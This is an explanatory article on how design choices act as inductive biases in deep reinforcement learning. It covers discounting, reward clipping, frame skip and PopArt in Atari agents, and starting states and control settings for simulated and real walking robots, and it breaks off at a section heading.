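# Design choices as inductive biases in deep reinforcement learning: how policy architecture, state and reward representation, and the training environment shape performance

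## How a reinforcement learning problem is set up, and where bias enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network determines that behaviour. Programs trained this way have matched or beaten people at Go, chess and many Atari video games, and the method is now one of the two main ways of controlling walking robots.

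Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) suggested in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that excitement over such results may have obscured how much they owe to built-in biases and tuning. Before learning starts, the designer must decide what information the agent receives, what actions it can take, what earns reward and when a practice run ends. Changing any one of these can change what the agent learns, sometimes by a lot, even if the algorithm stays the same.

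### The Markov decision process

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, writes it with six parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma, \rho_0)$:

- $S$, the states. A state holds everything about the present that bears on what happens next (the Markov property).
- $A$, the actions open to the agent.
- $P$, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. For a simulated robot this is the physics engine.
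- $R$, the reward function, which turns a state and an action into a number.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later reward counts.
- $\rho_0$, the initial-state distribution, from which the first state of each episode comes.

A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. To run an episode, the environment draws a first state from $\rho_0$, the policy picks an action, $P$ produces the next state and $R$ pays out a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards

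$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return that $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies a recursion, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t + \gamma V^\pi(S_{t+1})]$: the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. Many algorithms rely on this, because it lets them estimate long-run consequences without waiting for the episode to finish. Learning aims at the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$, which is the value averaged over starting states.

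The discount factor determines how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 decisions a second, both common settings for a walking robot, a reward one second away is weighted by 0.61 and a reward ten seconds away by less than 0.01. Even if the robot received a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return would be only 100.

Two algorithms recur in this field. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the current policy for a while, adjusts it slightly towards actions that turned out better than expected, and then discards the data. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) stores past experience and reuses it. It trains two networks to estimate the value of an action and learns from the lower estimate. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO as the most popular choice for legged robots.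 PPO needs a lot of experience, but simulated experience is easy to generate, and PPO reliably finds a good policy.

Ha and colleagues define the decision process with five parts and leave out $\rho_0$, the distribution of starting states, as many robotics papers do. Their formula for the probability of a whole trajectory does include the starting states, so the mathematics is correct, but leaving $\rho_0$ out of the definition makes it easy to forget that somebody chose it.

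### A walking robot in simulation

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a walking policy in simulation for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, then ran it on the real robot without further training. The Go1 has 18 degrees of freedom. Twelve are motorized joints, three per leg, and the other six are the position and orientation of the trunk. No motor moves the trunk directly, so the robot has to move it by pushing with its feet.

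So everything depends on contact with the ground, which is also hard to simulate. Ha and colleagues report that good algorithms compute the motion of a full humanoid in a fraction of a millisecond if there is no contact. Once a foot lands, the simulator also has to find forces that keep the foot from sinking into the floor and that respect the limits of friction.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz simulate the physics in steps of 2 milliseconds, and their policy issues a new action every 20 milliseconds, so each action is held for ten physics steps (an action repeat of ten). The policy receives 48 numbers: the trunk's linear velocity, its angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, and the velocity the user commands (three numbers each), plus the 12 joint angles, the 12 joint velocities, and the 12 numbers of the policy's previous action. These inputs leave out part of the full state,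 such as how slippery the floor is, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Roboticists often use "state" for both the full state and the policy's inputs, and "state representation" for the set of quantities the policy receives.

The policy's output is 12 numbers, one per joint. As in most work on legged robots, each one sets a target angle, and a PD (proportional-derivative) controller turns the target into a torque:

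$$\tau = k_p(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta) - k_d\,\dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the joint's angle and $\dot\theta$ its velocity. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second like a damper. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set $k_p = 20$ and $k_d = 0.5$. They multiply each output by 0.2 and add the result to the joint's angle in a normal standing pose.

Suppose the policy outputs 0.5 for a knee that is at rest in that pose. The target is then 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away, and the torque is 20 × 0.1 = 2 newton-metres. When the knee has covered half the distance and is turning at 1 radian per second, the torque has dropped to 20 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 newton-metres. Real motors depart from this rule, so for training Dowdy and Chagas Vaz fitted a small neural network to recordings from the robot's joints and used it to compute the torques.

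The joint usually doesn't reach its "target angle". A leg that bears weight needs a steady torque, and the rule gives one only while a gap remains between the actual angle and the target. With $k_p = 20$, holding 10 newton-metres means keeping the target half a radian beyond the actual angle. Ha and colleagues likewise distinguish this scheme from traditional position control. The policy is in effect commanding torque through a spring whose stiffness is a design choice. *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) uses a 29-joint humanoid, the Unitree G1, with outputs scaled by 0.25 and a $k_p$ of 200 at the knee and 20 at the ankle. From rest, an output of 0.5 produces 25 newton-metres at the knee and 2.5 at the ankle.

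An episode ends when time runs out or the robot falls, and the designer has to define a fall. In *Kamino* (2026), which presents a physics simulator, an episode for a walking robot ends after 10 seconds, or as soon as the robot's base drops below 0.12 metres or tilts by more than 1 radian. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), it ends after 16 seconds, or when any contact on the base exceeds 1 newton. If a robot tips 60 degrees without its base touching anything, the first rule ends the episode, while the second lets it continue, so the robot can still learn to recover.

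### Inductive bias

The idea of inductive bias comes from the older question of how a learner gets from examples to a general rule. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. In their toy-block illustration, a learner has to work out which blocks sit stably on a table after seeing a small blue cube that does and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, so the data can't show which is right. A learner that favours shape over colour will do better on the next blue sphere because of that preference, which did not come from the data.

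Some bias is therefore unavoidable. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. A bias helps only on problems it suits, and it can hurt performance on others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that, for any set of examples, at least one rule that fits them gets every new case wrong.

In reinforcement learning the definition needs some stretching, because the agent produces its own data. A policy that falls over at once collects experience of falling over. Whatever steers early behaviour also steers what the learner gets to learn from, so "anything other than the data" no longer has a clean edge. A workable version is this: an inductive bias is any choice, made by the designer and not learned from experience, that makes some policies a likelier outcome of training than others. Geffner (2021),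 in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, complains that the term is often vague, and that it traditionally meant the structure of the functions a network can express. The complaint is fair, and a definition this broad is useful only if one can point at the particular choices. For a walking robot they are:

- The observation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz include the trunk's linear velocity, which they had to estimate on the real robot by filtering sensor readings. The policy in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* also receives 48 numbers, but with a gait clock and a standing flag where the linear velocity would be.
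- The action space. Small offsets around a standing pose mean that an untrained Go1 fidgets near a stable stance, where random torques would tend to make it collapse.
- The reward. The Go1's has 19 terms. Two of them measure how well the robot follows the commanded velocity, and most of the rest concern how it should move while doing so.
- The network. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The policies in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), also for 12 joints, make do with three layers of 128.
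- The start and end of episodes, including the definition of a fall.
- The control rate. The Go1's policy learned at 50 decisions a second, and on the real robot it looked more agile and stable at 100. That was a judgement by eye.

*MLREF* takes the narrower view that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned", because $R$ is the only part of the objective specific to the task. This claim holds if the other five parts never vary and training always finds the optimum, but neither assumption is safe for robots.

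### Changing the optimum and changing the path to it

A design choice can change which policy is optimal, or it can leave the optimal policy unchanged but affect how easily training finds it.

The discount factor can change which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth a reward of 1 by two routes. The short route takes 10 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while the long one takes 50 steps and always succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route is worth 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72 and the long one 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, so the optimal policy takes the short route. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 0.79 and 0.95, so it takes the long route. The switch comes at about $\gamma = 0.9944$. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the optimal policy maximises the chance of success without discounting, but that a quicker, less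 reliable policy can replace it with enough discounting.

Small changes to $\gamma$ often do nothing, though. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, recall a classical result for problems with finitely many states and actions: the range of discount factors splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The value of any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, there are finitely many policies to compare, and two such curves that aren't identical can cross only finitely often. Above the last crossing one policy stays optimal all the way up to 1. (A robot's joint angles are continuous, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly.)

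Torque limits also introduce bias, because they rule out every gait that needs more torque than the limit allows. A survival bonus, which is a constant reward for each step without a fall, introduces bias too, since it can make standing still earn more reward than walking.

The choice of starting states usually changes how soon the learner first sees a reward, without changing which policy is optimal. Suppose a lock opens after ten correct left-or-right choices in a row, one mistake ends the episode, and only opening the lock earns a reward. A policy that guesses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. If training starts episodes with five choices already made correctly, it succeeds once in 32. The optimal policy stays the same because, when the policy has access to the full state, one policy is optimal from every state, however the starting states are weighted. This doesn't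 help with states that never come up in training. If a robot never starts on its back and never ends up there, all ways of behaving on its back are equally optimal, so training doesn't favor a good one.

Similarly, the definition of $J(\pi)$ doesn't refer to a network, so two networks that can both represent the optimal policy share the same optimum and differ only in how the updates move through the space of policies. But a network without memory that receives joint angles and no velocities may be unable to represent the optimal policy, in which case the best policy it can reach is a different one. Gordon and desJardins make much the same distinction between representational bias, which fixes the hypotheses a learner can express, and procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it searches them.

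Many design choices both make learning easier and change which policy is optimal. Ending an episode when the agent falls saves simulation time that it would otherwise spend on the floor. It also cuts off all later rewards, and if those would have been mostly penalties, the best policy is to fall early. Discounting can also make learning easier, which the two-route example leaves out. Hessel and colleagues note that agents trained on a discounted return often achieve a higher undiscounted return than agents trained on the undiscounted return directly, because a short horizon is easier to learn. The discounted objective has a slightly wrong optimum, but training gets close enough to it to produce a better policy. Reward shaping makes the same trade-off when it adds terms to make a task easier, as does environment shaping, the broader term for changing any part of the environment for that purpose.

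### Speed against generality

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, describe bias as "training data in disguise", meaning that a learner without the right assumptions can make up for them with more examples. By that account, the advantage of building in bias should shrink as data grow. Robots trained in simulation have a lot of data. The training runs in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* use 4,096 copies of the robot at once and 1.966 billion samples per policy, which at 50 decisions a second is about 15 months of continuous walking. Yet designers of such systems still specify a great deal by hand. The lock example suggests that this is partly because experience is only useful if it contains some reward to learn from, so a billion samples of falling over are not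 much more useful than a million.

The drawback of a bias appears when the task changes. Hessel and colleagues write that stronger biases can make learning faster, while weaker ones can give an algorithm that works on more problems. Their example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that dropped the Go-specific knowledge and human games that its predecessor AlphaGo relied on. It played Go better than AlphaGo had, and the same method also learned chess and shogi. They add that biases take work to get right, and that this work is often invisible, since a researcher can copy settings from an earlier paper without knowing how long they took to find or how narrowly they apply. Atari research had a set of such hand-tuned settings, which many considered essential to good performance.

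## Atari games: hand-tuned settings against learned ones

Those settings go back to DQN (deep Q-network), the DeepMind program that in 2015 learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games from the screen image. Its designers wanted one program, with one set of tuning values, to cope with very different games, so they simplified every game in the same way:

- Reward clipping. A reward above 1 counts as 1, and a reward below −1 counts as −1.
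- A fixed discount factor of 0.99.
- An action repeat of 4, which Atari researchers call frame skip. The console draws 60 frames a second, and the program chooses an action 15 times a second.
- Image preprocessing. The program shrinks each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 grey image and gives the network the last four images together, so that the network can tell which way things are moving.

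These settings are still in use. The Atari agents in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same frame skip, the same stacks of four grey images, and rewards clipped to their sign.

Hessel and colleagues replaced each of the four hand-tuned settings with a component that adjusts itself during training, and measured how much performance dropped. Their agent used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy alongside a value estimate and makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than estimated. For three of the four settings, they also ran the agent with neither the hand-tuned setting nor the learned one.

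| | Hand-tuned | Neither | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward size | Clip to between −1 and 1 | Raw rewards | PopArt normalisation |
| Discount | Fixed | No discounting | Meta-gradients |
| Length of each action | 4 frames | 1 frame | Chosen by the policy, up to 6 repeats |
| Observation | Four small grey images | (not tested) | Raw colour frames and a recurrent network |

### Rescaling returns instead of clipping rewards

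Researchers clip rewards because, in A2C and many similar algorithms, the size of an update grows with the size of the return. A learning rate that suits Pong, where a point is worth 1, is far too high for a game with rewards in the thousands. Clipping gives rewards a similar scale across games, but it changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but an agent trained with clipped rewards gets the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet. If every reward in a game is at least 1, the agent learns to score as often as possible, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

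PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. The last layer of the network outputs a normalised value $n(s) = w \cdot f(s) + b$, where $f(s)$ is the output of the layers below. The actual value estimate is $v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$. When a new return $G$ arrives, PopArt takes three steps:

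1. It moves its running estimates of the returns' mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ towards the new data, giving $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$.
2. It adjusts the last layer so that $v(s)$ stays the same in every state: $w' = w\sigma/\sigma'$ and $b' = (\sigma b + \mu - \mu')/\sigma'$.
3. It trains the network on the normalised error, $(G - \mu')/\sigma' - n(s)$, which has a similar size in every game.

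Suppose $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and the estimate for some state is 5. A few large returns then move $\mu$ to 10 and $\sigma$ to 20. Without step 2, the estimate would jump to 20 × 5 + 10 = 110, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Step 2 changes the normalised value from 5 to −0.25, so the estimate stays at 20 × (−0.25) + 10 = 5.

In tests on 57 games, a variant of DQN did at least as well with PopArt as with reward clipping on 32. PopArt also changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership, which earns many points and opens the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent still scored more in Time Pilot in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest this is partly because both agents used a discount of 0.99, so they looked only a dozen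 or so seconds ahead.

PopArt matters more when one network learns all the games at once, since games with large rewards otherwise dominate the updates. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, 2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. On the usual scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, the agent's median score with raw rewards was 0.3% without PopArt and 107.0% with it. With clipped rewards, the medians were 59.7% and 110.7%, so clipping had solved only part of the problem.

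In a test on Catch, a very simple game, PopArt helped with very large rewards but not with very small ones. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a score of 0.002 for A2C and 0.996 for A2C with PopArt when every reward was 1,000 times larger than normal. When every reward was 1,000 times smaller, both stayed close to random play.

### Learning the discount

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, showed how sensitive Atari scores are to the discount. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995, with no other change, lifted the median score of their baseline agent from 144% to 212% in games that began from positions a human player had reached. Their method adjusts $\gamma$ while the agent trains:

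1. The agent plays for a while and updates its network weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, using returns computed with the current $\gamma$.
2. It plays some more, and the new experience gives a measure $J'$ of how good the updated policy is. This measure uses a fixed reference discount.
3. Since $\theta'$ is a smooth function of $\gamma$, the chain rule gives the effect of $\gamma$ on the measure: $\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}$.
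4. The algorithm moves $\gamma$ a little in the direction that would have raised $J'$.

A value estimate that is right for one $\gamma$ is wrong for another, so the network also receives the current $\gamma$ as an input. Without that input, the median score fell from 268% to 183%, which is worse than the baseline with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.995.

Someone still has to choose the reference discount in step 2, and the choice affects the result. Xu and colleagues got 233% with a reference of 0.99 and 268% with 0.995. Hessel and colleagues set it to 1, so that the undiscounted return guides the learning of $\gamma$. They tried this first on a toy problem with nine states in a row, where fixed discounts between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. The learned discount started at 0.95 and fell until the agent matched the best fixed setting.

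On Atari, the learned discounts varied so much between games that no single fixed discount could have matched them all. The horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of decisions over which rewards still count. It grew to almost 1,000 or more in Robotank and Bank Heist, but shrank during training in Double Dunk.

### Learning how long to hold an action

Holding each action for several frames saves computation and helps the agent explore, because an untrained agent that picks a new direction 60 times a second mostly jitters in place. Holding also widens the gap in value between good and bad actions, which makes them easier to rank with noisy estimates. The drawback is that the agent reacts more slowly.

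How long an agent should repeat an action depends on the situation. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016), which gave an agent a choice of two durations, uses the game Seaquest as its example. A submarine deep down and short of oxygen should go up for a long time, while other situations need quick changes of action. Hessel and colleagues' agent has two outputs, one for the action and one for how many times to repeat it. It samples from both, and the same learning rule trains both, so a duration that leads to a better return than expected becomes more likely. The agent cannot choose a new action until the repeats end. *Select before Act* (2025) calls such methods open-loop. Closed-loop methods decide at every step whether to keep repeating, so they can react to an emergency.

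A second toy problem shows why a fixed length can be awkward. Eleven states form a ring, one action moves the agent forward by one state, and the only reward comes from stopping on the eleventh. An agent that always moves ten states at a time lands there on its first move, while one that always moves three at a time overshoots and needs 21 steps, nearly two laps, to land on it.

### Learning from raw frames

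The Atari screen flickers, so an object may be missing from any single frame. Standard preprocessing therefore merges the last two frames of each group of four. Hessel and colleagues dropped this step and gave the network one raw colour frame per decision, which contains about 100,000 numbers, compared with 28,000 in a stack of four small grey images.

Two convolutional layers process the frame and pass the result to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a set of numbers from one decision to the next. Training determines what the network stores in them. To play well, it has to learn to keep track of objects that are missing from the current frame but still in the game, and to work out speeds from what it has stored.

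### Results on the 57 games

Hessel and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel, and repeated each run with 8 random seeds. They started from the agent with all four learned components, replaced one component at a time, and compared median scores.

- Action length: the learned lengths did almost as well as the fixed 4 frames. Acting on every frame kept pace for the first 100 million frames and then levelled off, perhaps because that agent explored less.
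- Discount: the learned discount did slightly better than the fixed one. The agent with no discounting did very poorly overall, although in Bowling it beat Rainbow and ApeX, two of the strongest Atari agents of the time.
- Reward size: clipping kept a significant lead over PopArt, and raw rewards did very poorly. PopArt was still much better on a few games, such as Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy.
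- Observation: raw frames with the recurrent network did best.

In the last comparison, the agent with the standard images also had no memory, so the memory alone might explain the gain. The discount result is also weaker than it looks, because the conventional value of 0.99 may have been easy to beat. Xu and colleagues found that 0.995 worked much better for their own agent.

Hessel and colleagues suspect that clipping won because it does more than fix the scale of rewards. It also teaches the agent to score often, which in many Atari games is a good stand-in for scoring high and may be easier to learn. Time Pilot fits this explanation. A policy that chooses its own durations can copy the hand-tuned setting by choosing 4 every time, and a learned discount can settle at 0.99. PopArt cannot make a ghost worth the same as a pellet, so it cannot reproduce clipping's simplification, if that is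 what helps.

### Moving to control tasks without retuning

The same researchers then used 28 simulated physics tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite to compare the fully learned agent with one that had all the Atari settings. They removed the convolutional layers from both agents, because the observations are not images, and had each policy output the mean and variance of a continuous action instead of a choice between buttons. They made no other changes and did no further tuning.

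The learned agent did much better on average and was rarely worse on any task. On average, it also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few.

Rewards in this suite lie between 0 and 1, so clipping has no effect. The Atari agent must have done worse because of its other settings or because it lacked PopArt, and the experiment didn't separate these causes. The learned agent also has hand-set values, including a step size for PopArt, a learning rate for the discount and the limit of six repeats. But these values worked unchanged on both benchmarks, unlike the Atari settings.

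### How the settings interact

Hessel and colleagues object to retuning the hand-set settings for each new problem because the settings depend on one another, so a designer has to search over combinations. They give action repeat and the discount as an example.

Suppose an agent chooses an action on every frame with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its horizon is 100 frames, or 1.7 seconds. Now let it hold each action for 4 frames. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.99, the horizon is still 100 decisions, but these now take up 400 frames. To keep the horizon at 100 frames, the discount for one decision has to equal the old discount over four frames:

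$$0.99^4 \approx 0.96$$

That gives a horizon of about 25 decisions. Leaving $\gamma$ alone also makes the returns larger. In a game that gives 1 point per frame forever, the return is 100 for the original agent, about 100 for the agent with the adjusted discount, and 400 for the agent that keeps $\gamma$ at 0.99. Larger returns mean larger updates, so the learning rate may need to change too. The same applies to walking robots, whose policies also hold each action for several simulation steps.

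Experiments that vary the action repeat can therefore be hard to interpret. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play Street Fighter II against scripted opponents. The agent won 74% of its games when it held each action for 4 frames, 89% with 8 frames, and 100% with either 16 frames or 60 (one decision per second). Agents that chose their own durations won 83% when the longest option was 16 frames and 100% when they could also choose 32. These agents mostly chose long holds regardless of what was happening in the fight, and did no better than agents with a well-chosen fixed duration.

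Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weakness in the scripted opponent: it loses to the same move repeated over and over, and long holds make that strategy easy to find. But they also kept the discount at 0.94 per decision, which gave the 4-frame agent a horizon of about 67 frames and the 60-frame agent a horizon of about 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the longer horizon.

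### Frame stacking, action sets and lost lives

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) varied frame skip and frame stacking on five Atari games, with 5 seeds each, while keeping the algorithm, DQN, the same. Both choices had a large effect. The tests were part of a wider argument that researchers should care less about scores and more about understanding.

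Castro concludes that an Atari game, as the agent sees it, is not a Markov decision process with the current screen as its state. If the current screen held everything relevant, earlier screens would add no information. With the usual settings, the agent sees 8 of the last 16 frames, merged in pairs. The frame-stacking result is better evidence for Castro's conclusion than the frame-skip result, because changing the frame skip would change scores even in a fully observed game.

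Castro found that the choice of available actions can also have a large effect on scores. An Atari joystick has nine positions and a fire button, which makes 18 possible actions, but in many games several of them do the same thing. Most software therefore offers a reduced set by default, such as the 8 actions in Phoenix.

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some researchers end the training episode as soon as the agent loses one. After an episode ends there is no more reward, so the agent learns to treat a lost life as the loss of everything that would have followed. If the episode continues until the game is over, a lost life costs much less. Castro found that this choice, too, has a large effect, and that the default depends on the software:

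| Library | Does a lost life end the episode by default? |
|---|---|
| Gymnasium | No |
| Dopamine | No |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Yes |
| CleanRL | Yes |

Two researchers who run DQN on the same game with default settings may therefore be training on different problems, and published results differ in the same way. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), the DQN, Rainbow and IQN agents all ended training episodes at the first lost life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) had recommended ending episodes only when the game itself ends. Yet *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still describes ending on a lost life as the standard convention. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a milder version, in which the game continues but the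 learning algorithm treats the lost life as an ending, and concluded that scores obtained this way are not comparable with others.

Default settings can also combine by accident. The Atari agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) held each action for 16 frames because the game interface and a second piece of software each applied a frame skip of 4. The paper lists this as a deviation from the standard protocol. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, holding actions this long would extend the horizon to 1,600 frames, or 27 seconds.

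### The case for removing hand-built knowledge

Hessel and colleagues conclude that Atari research should drop these settings. They point out that the settings take effort to tune, that a fixed value can't change as training goes on, and that a good heuristic can hide a weakness in the learning algorithm. For example, reward clipping hides a problem with reward scale in agents that fail without it.

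Hessel and colleagues take AlphaZero as their example, because it outplayed AlphaGo with less built-in knowledge of Go. But AlphaZero still had the exact rules of each game, which it used to search ahead, and it could play as many games against itself as its computers allowed. Built-in knowledge is easiest to give up when a program can learn it from more experience. Reward clipping instead replaces the objective with one that may be easier to learn, and no amount of extra play teaches an agent to pursue a different objective. Hessel and colleagues accept that clipping still helps on several games, and leave open what general method could match it.

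In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard algorithms remain specialised. Rainbow, built for Atari, has a learning rate of 0.0000625, while TD3, common for simulated robots, has one of 0.001. Their own algorithm, MR.Q, aims for generality by learning to translate every problem's observations and actions into a common internal form, so the rest of the algorithm always receives the same kind of input. With the same fixed settings on 118 environments, including Atari games and robot control, it was competitive with algorithms designed for each benchmark.

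## Simulated walking: eight environment choices tested one at a time

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, kept the agent fixed and changed the problem, whereas Hessel and colleagues looked for one agent that could handle many problems. They trained simulated robots to walk and examined eight features of the environment: starting states, state representation, action repeat, how episodes end, curricula, the choice between commanding torques and joint angles, the survival bonus, and torque limits.

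Reda and colleagues come from computer animation, where a designer starts with an idea of how a character should move and has to build an environment around it. Researchers who work on algorithms usually take a finished environment from a benchmark, so they never face these decisions. The work, published at a 2020 conference on motion and games, was an early systematic study of environment design. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), a paper on controlling electricity grids, listed it among a few earlier studies and still called the topic underexplored.

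### Five robots and one algorithm

The robots come with PyBullet, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg with 3 joints. Walker2D and HalfCheetah, a runner, each have two legs and 6 joints. These three robots move only in a vertical plane. Ant has four legs and 8 joints, and Humanoid has 17 joints. The reward increases with forward speed, includes a survival bonus, and subtracts penalties for effort, collisions and joints near their limits. The policy chooses torques 60 times a second. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if any robot except HalfCheetah falls.

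Reda and colleagues used TD3 with the same settings throughout: a discount of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.001, two hidden layers of 256 units and batches of 100 stored transitions. They ran each experiment ten times, with the same ten random seeds, and averaged the results. Most results appear as learning curves, with exact scores only for the starting states. For curricula, they reviewed earlier work and ran no experiment, and they took the torque-limit results from a colleague's thesis.

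Varying one choice at a time gives a clean comparison, but it can't show how the choices interact. It also keeps the algorithm's settings fixed, and those may suit the default environment better than an altered one. Reda and colleagues warn that their benchmarks are fairly simple and that other algorithms may respond differently.

These benchmarks are simple, as can be seen from the closely related versions of the robots for another simulator, MuJoCo. According to *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, an announcement by their maintainer, the Farama Foundation, the robot models date from around 2012 and don't resemble actual robots, and current algorithms such as TD3 can solve even the hardest tasks. Hundreds of papers have still used them. For several versions, Walker2D's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, until the maintainers made them equal. Results on such robots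 can establish that a choice matters and suggest why, but the value that works best on them can't be assumed to suit a real machine.

### Starting states

By default, PyBullet begins every episode with the robot in nearly the same pose, shifting each joint by a random angle between −0.1 and 0.1 radians (less than 6 degrees either way). Reda and colleagues widened this range with a parameter $\kappa$, drawing each joint angle from between $\kappa$ times the joint's lower limit and $\kappa$ times its upper limit. At $\kappa = 1$, a joint can start anywhere it can physically go. They use $\kappa = 0$ to label the default starts.

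They trained policies at each width and tested them at the same width. They also tested the narrow-start policies at the wider settings.

| Robot | Width $\kappa$ in the test | Trained at that width | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0 | 2,459 | (same) |
| | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| | 0.5 | 1,792 | 199 |
| | 0.6 | 1,497 | 131 |
| | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,300 | (same) |
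| | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| | 0.5 | 529 | 326 |
| | 1 | 529 | 326 |
| Ant | 0 | 3,422 | (same) |
| | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,808 | (same) |
| | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

A Walker2D policy trained on a narrow range of starting poses walks well from the usual pose. When the range is widened to 0.5, it scores 199, while a policy trained at that width scores 1,792. The robot and the physics are the same for both policies, but the narrowly trained one never had to act in most of the poses in the wider range.

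The scores in the third column also fall as the range of starting states widens. Reda and colleagues explain that experience from very different starts covers disconnected regions of the state space, which makes it hard for the policy to learn anything at first, whereas a narrow range lets it concentrate. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with learning. A robot that starts with its legs folded has to recover before it can earn any reward for speed, and from some poses recovery may be impossible, so the best possible score is probably lower at $\kappa = 1$ than at 0. The table doesn't separate these two effects. It also doesn't include widely trained policies started from the ordinary pose, so it is unknown how much, if at all, wide training hurts performance from that pose.

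HalfCheetah is the exception, as its narrow policy did slightly better on wide starts than the policy trained on them. Reda and colleagues think that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable enough on the ground that they soon settle into similar positions wherever they begin. This explanation fits HalfCheetah better than Ant, whose narrow policy scored only about half as much as the policy trained on wide starts.

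Hopper's scores at 0.5 and 1 are identical to the second decimal place in the original (528.76 and 325.70). Separate sets of training runs are very unlikely to agree so closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other, and it's unclear which width the numbers belong to.

Narrow starts are still the default in common software. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the MuJoCo version of *Walker2D* gives a starting noise of 0.005, twenty times smaller than PyBullet's. For robot arms, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much the same benefit from variety. On a task of twisting a leg into place, policies trained from diverse starting positions succeeded from a much broader range of positions than policies trained with a curriculum built on demonstrations. With few simulated robots running at once, training made progress from positions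 close to the goal, but the policy learned the whole task from the beginning only when many ran at once. So at least part of the difficulty with wide starts is that they need more data, which a fast simulator can supply.

### What the policy observes

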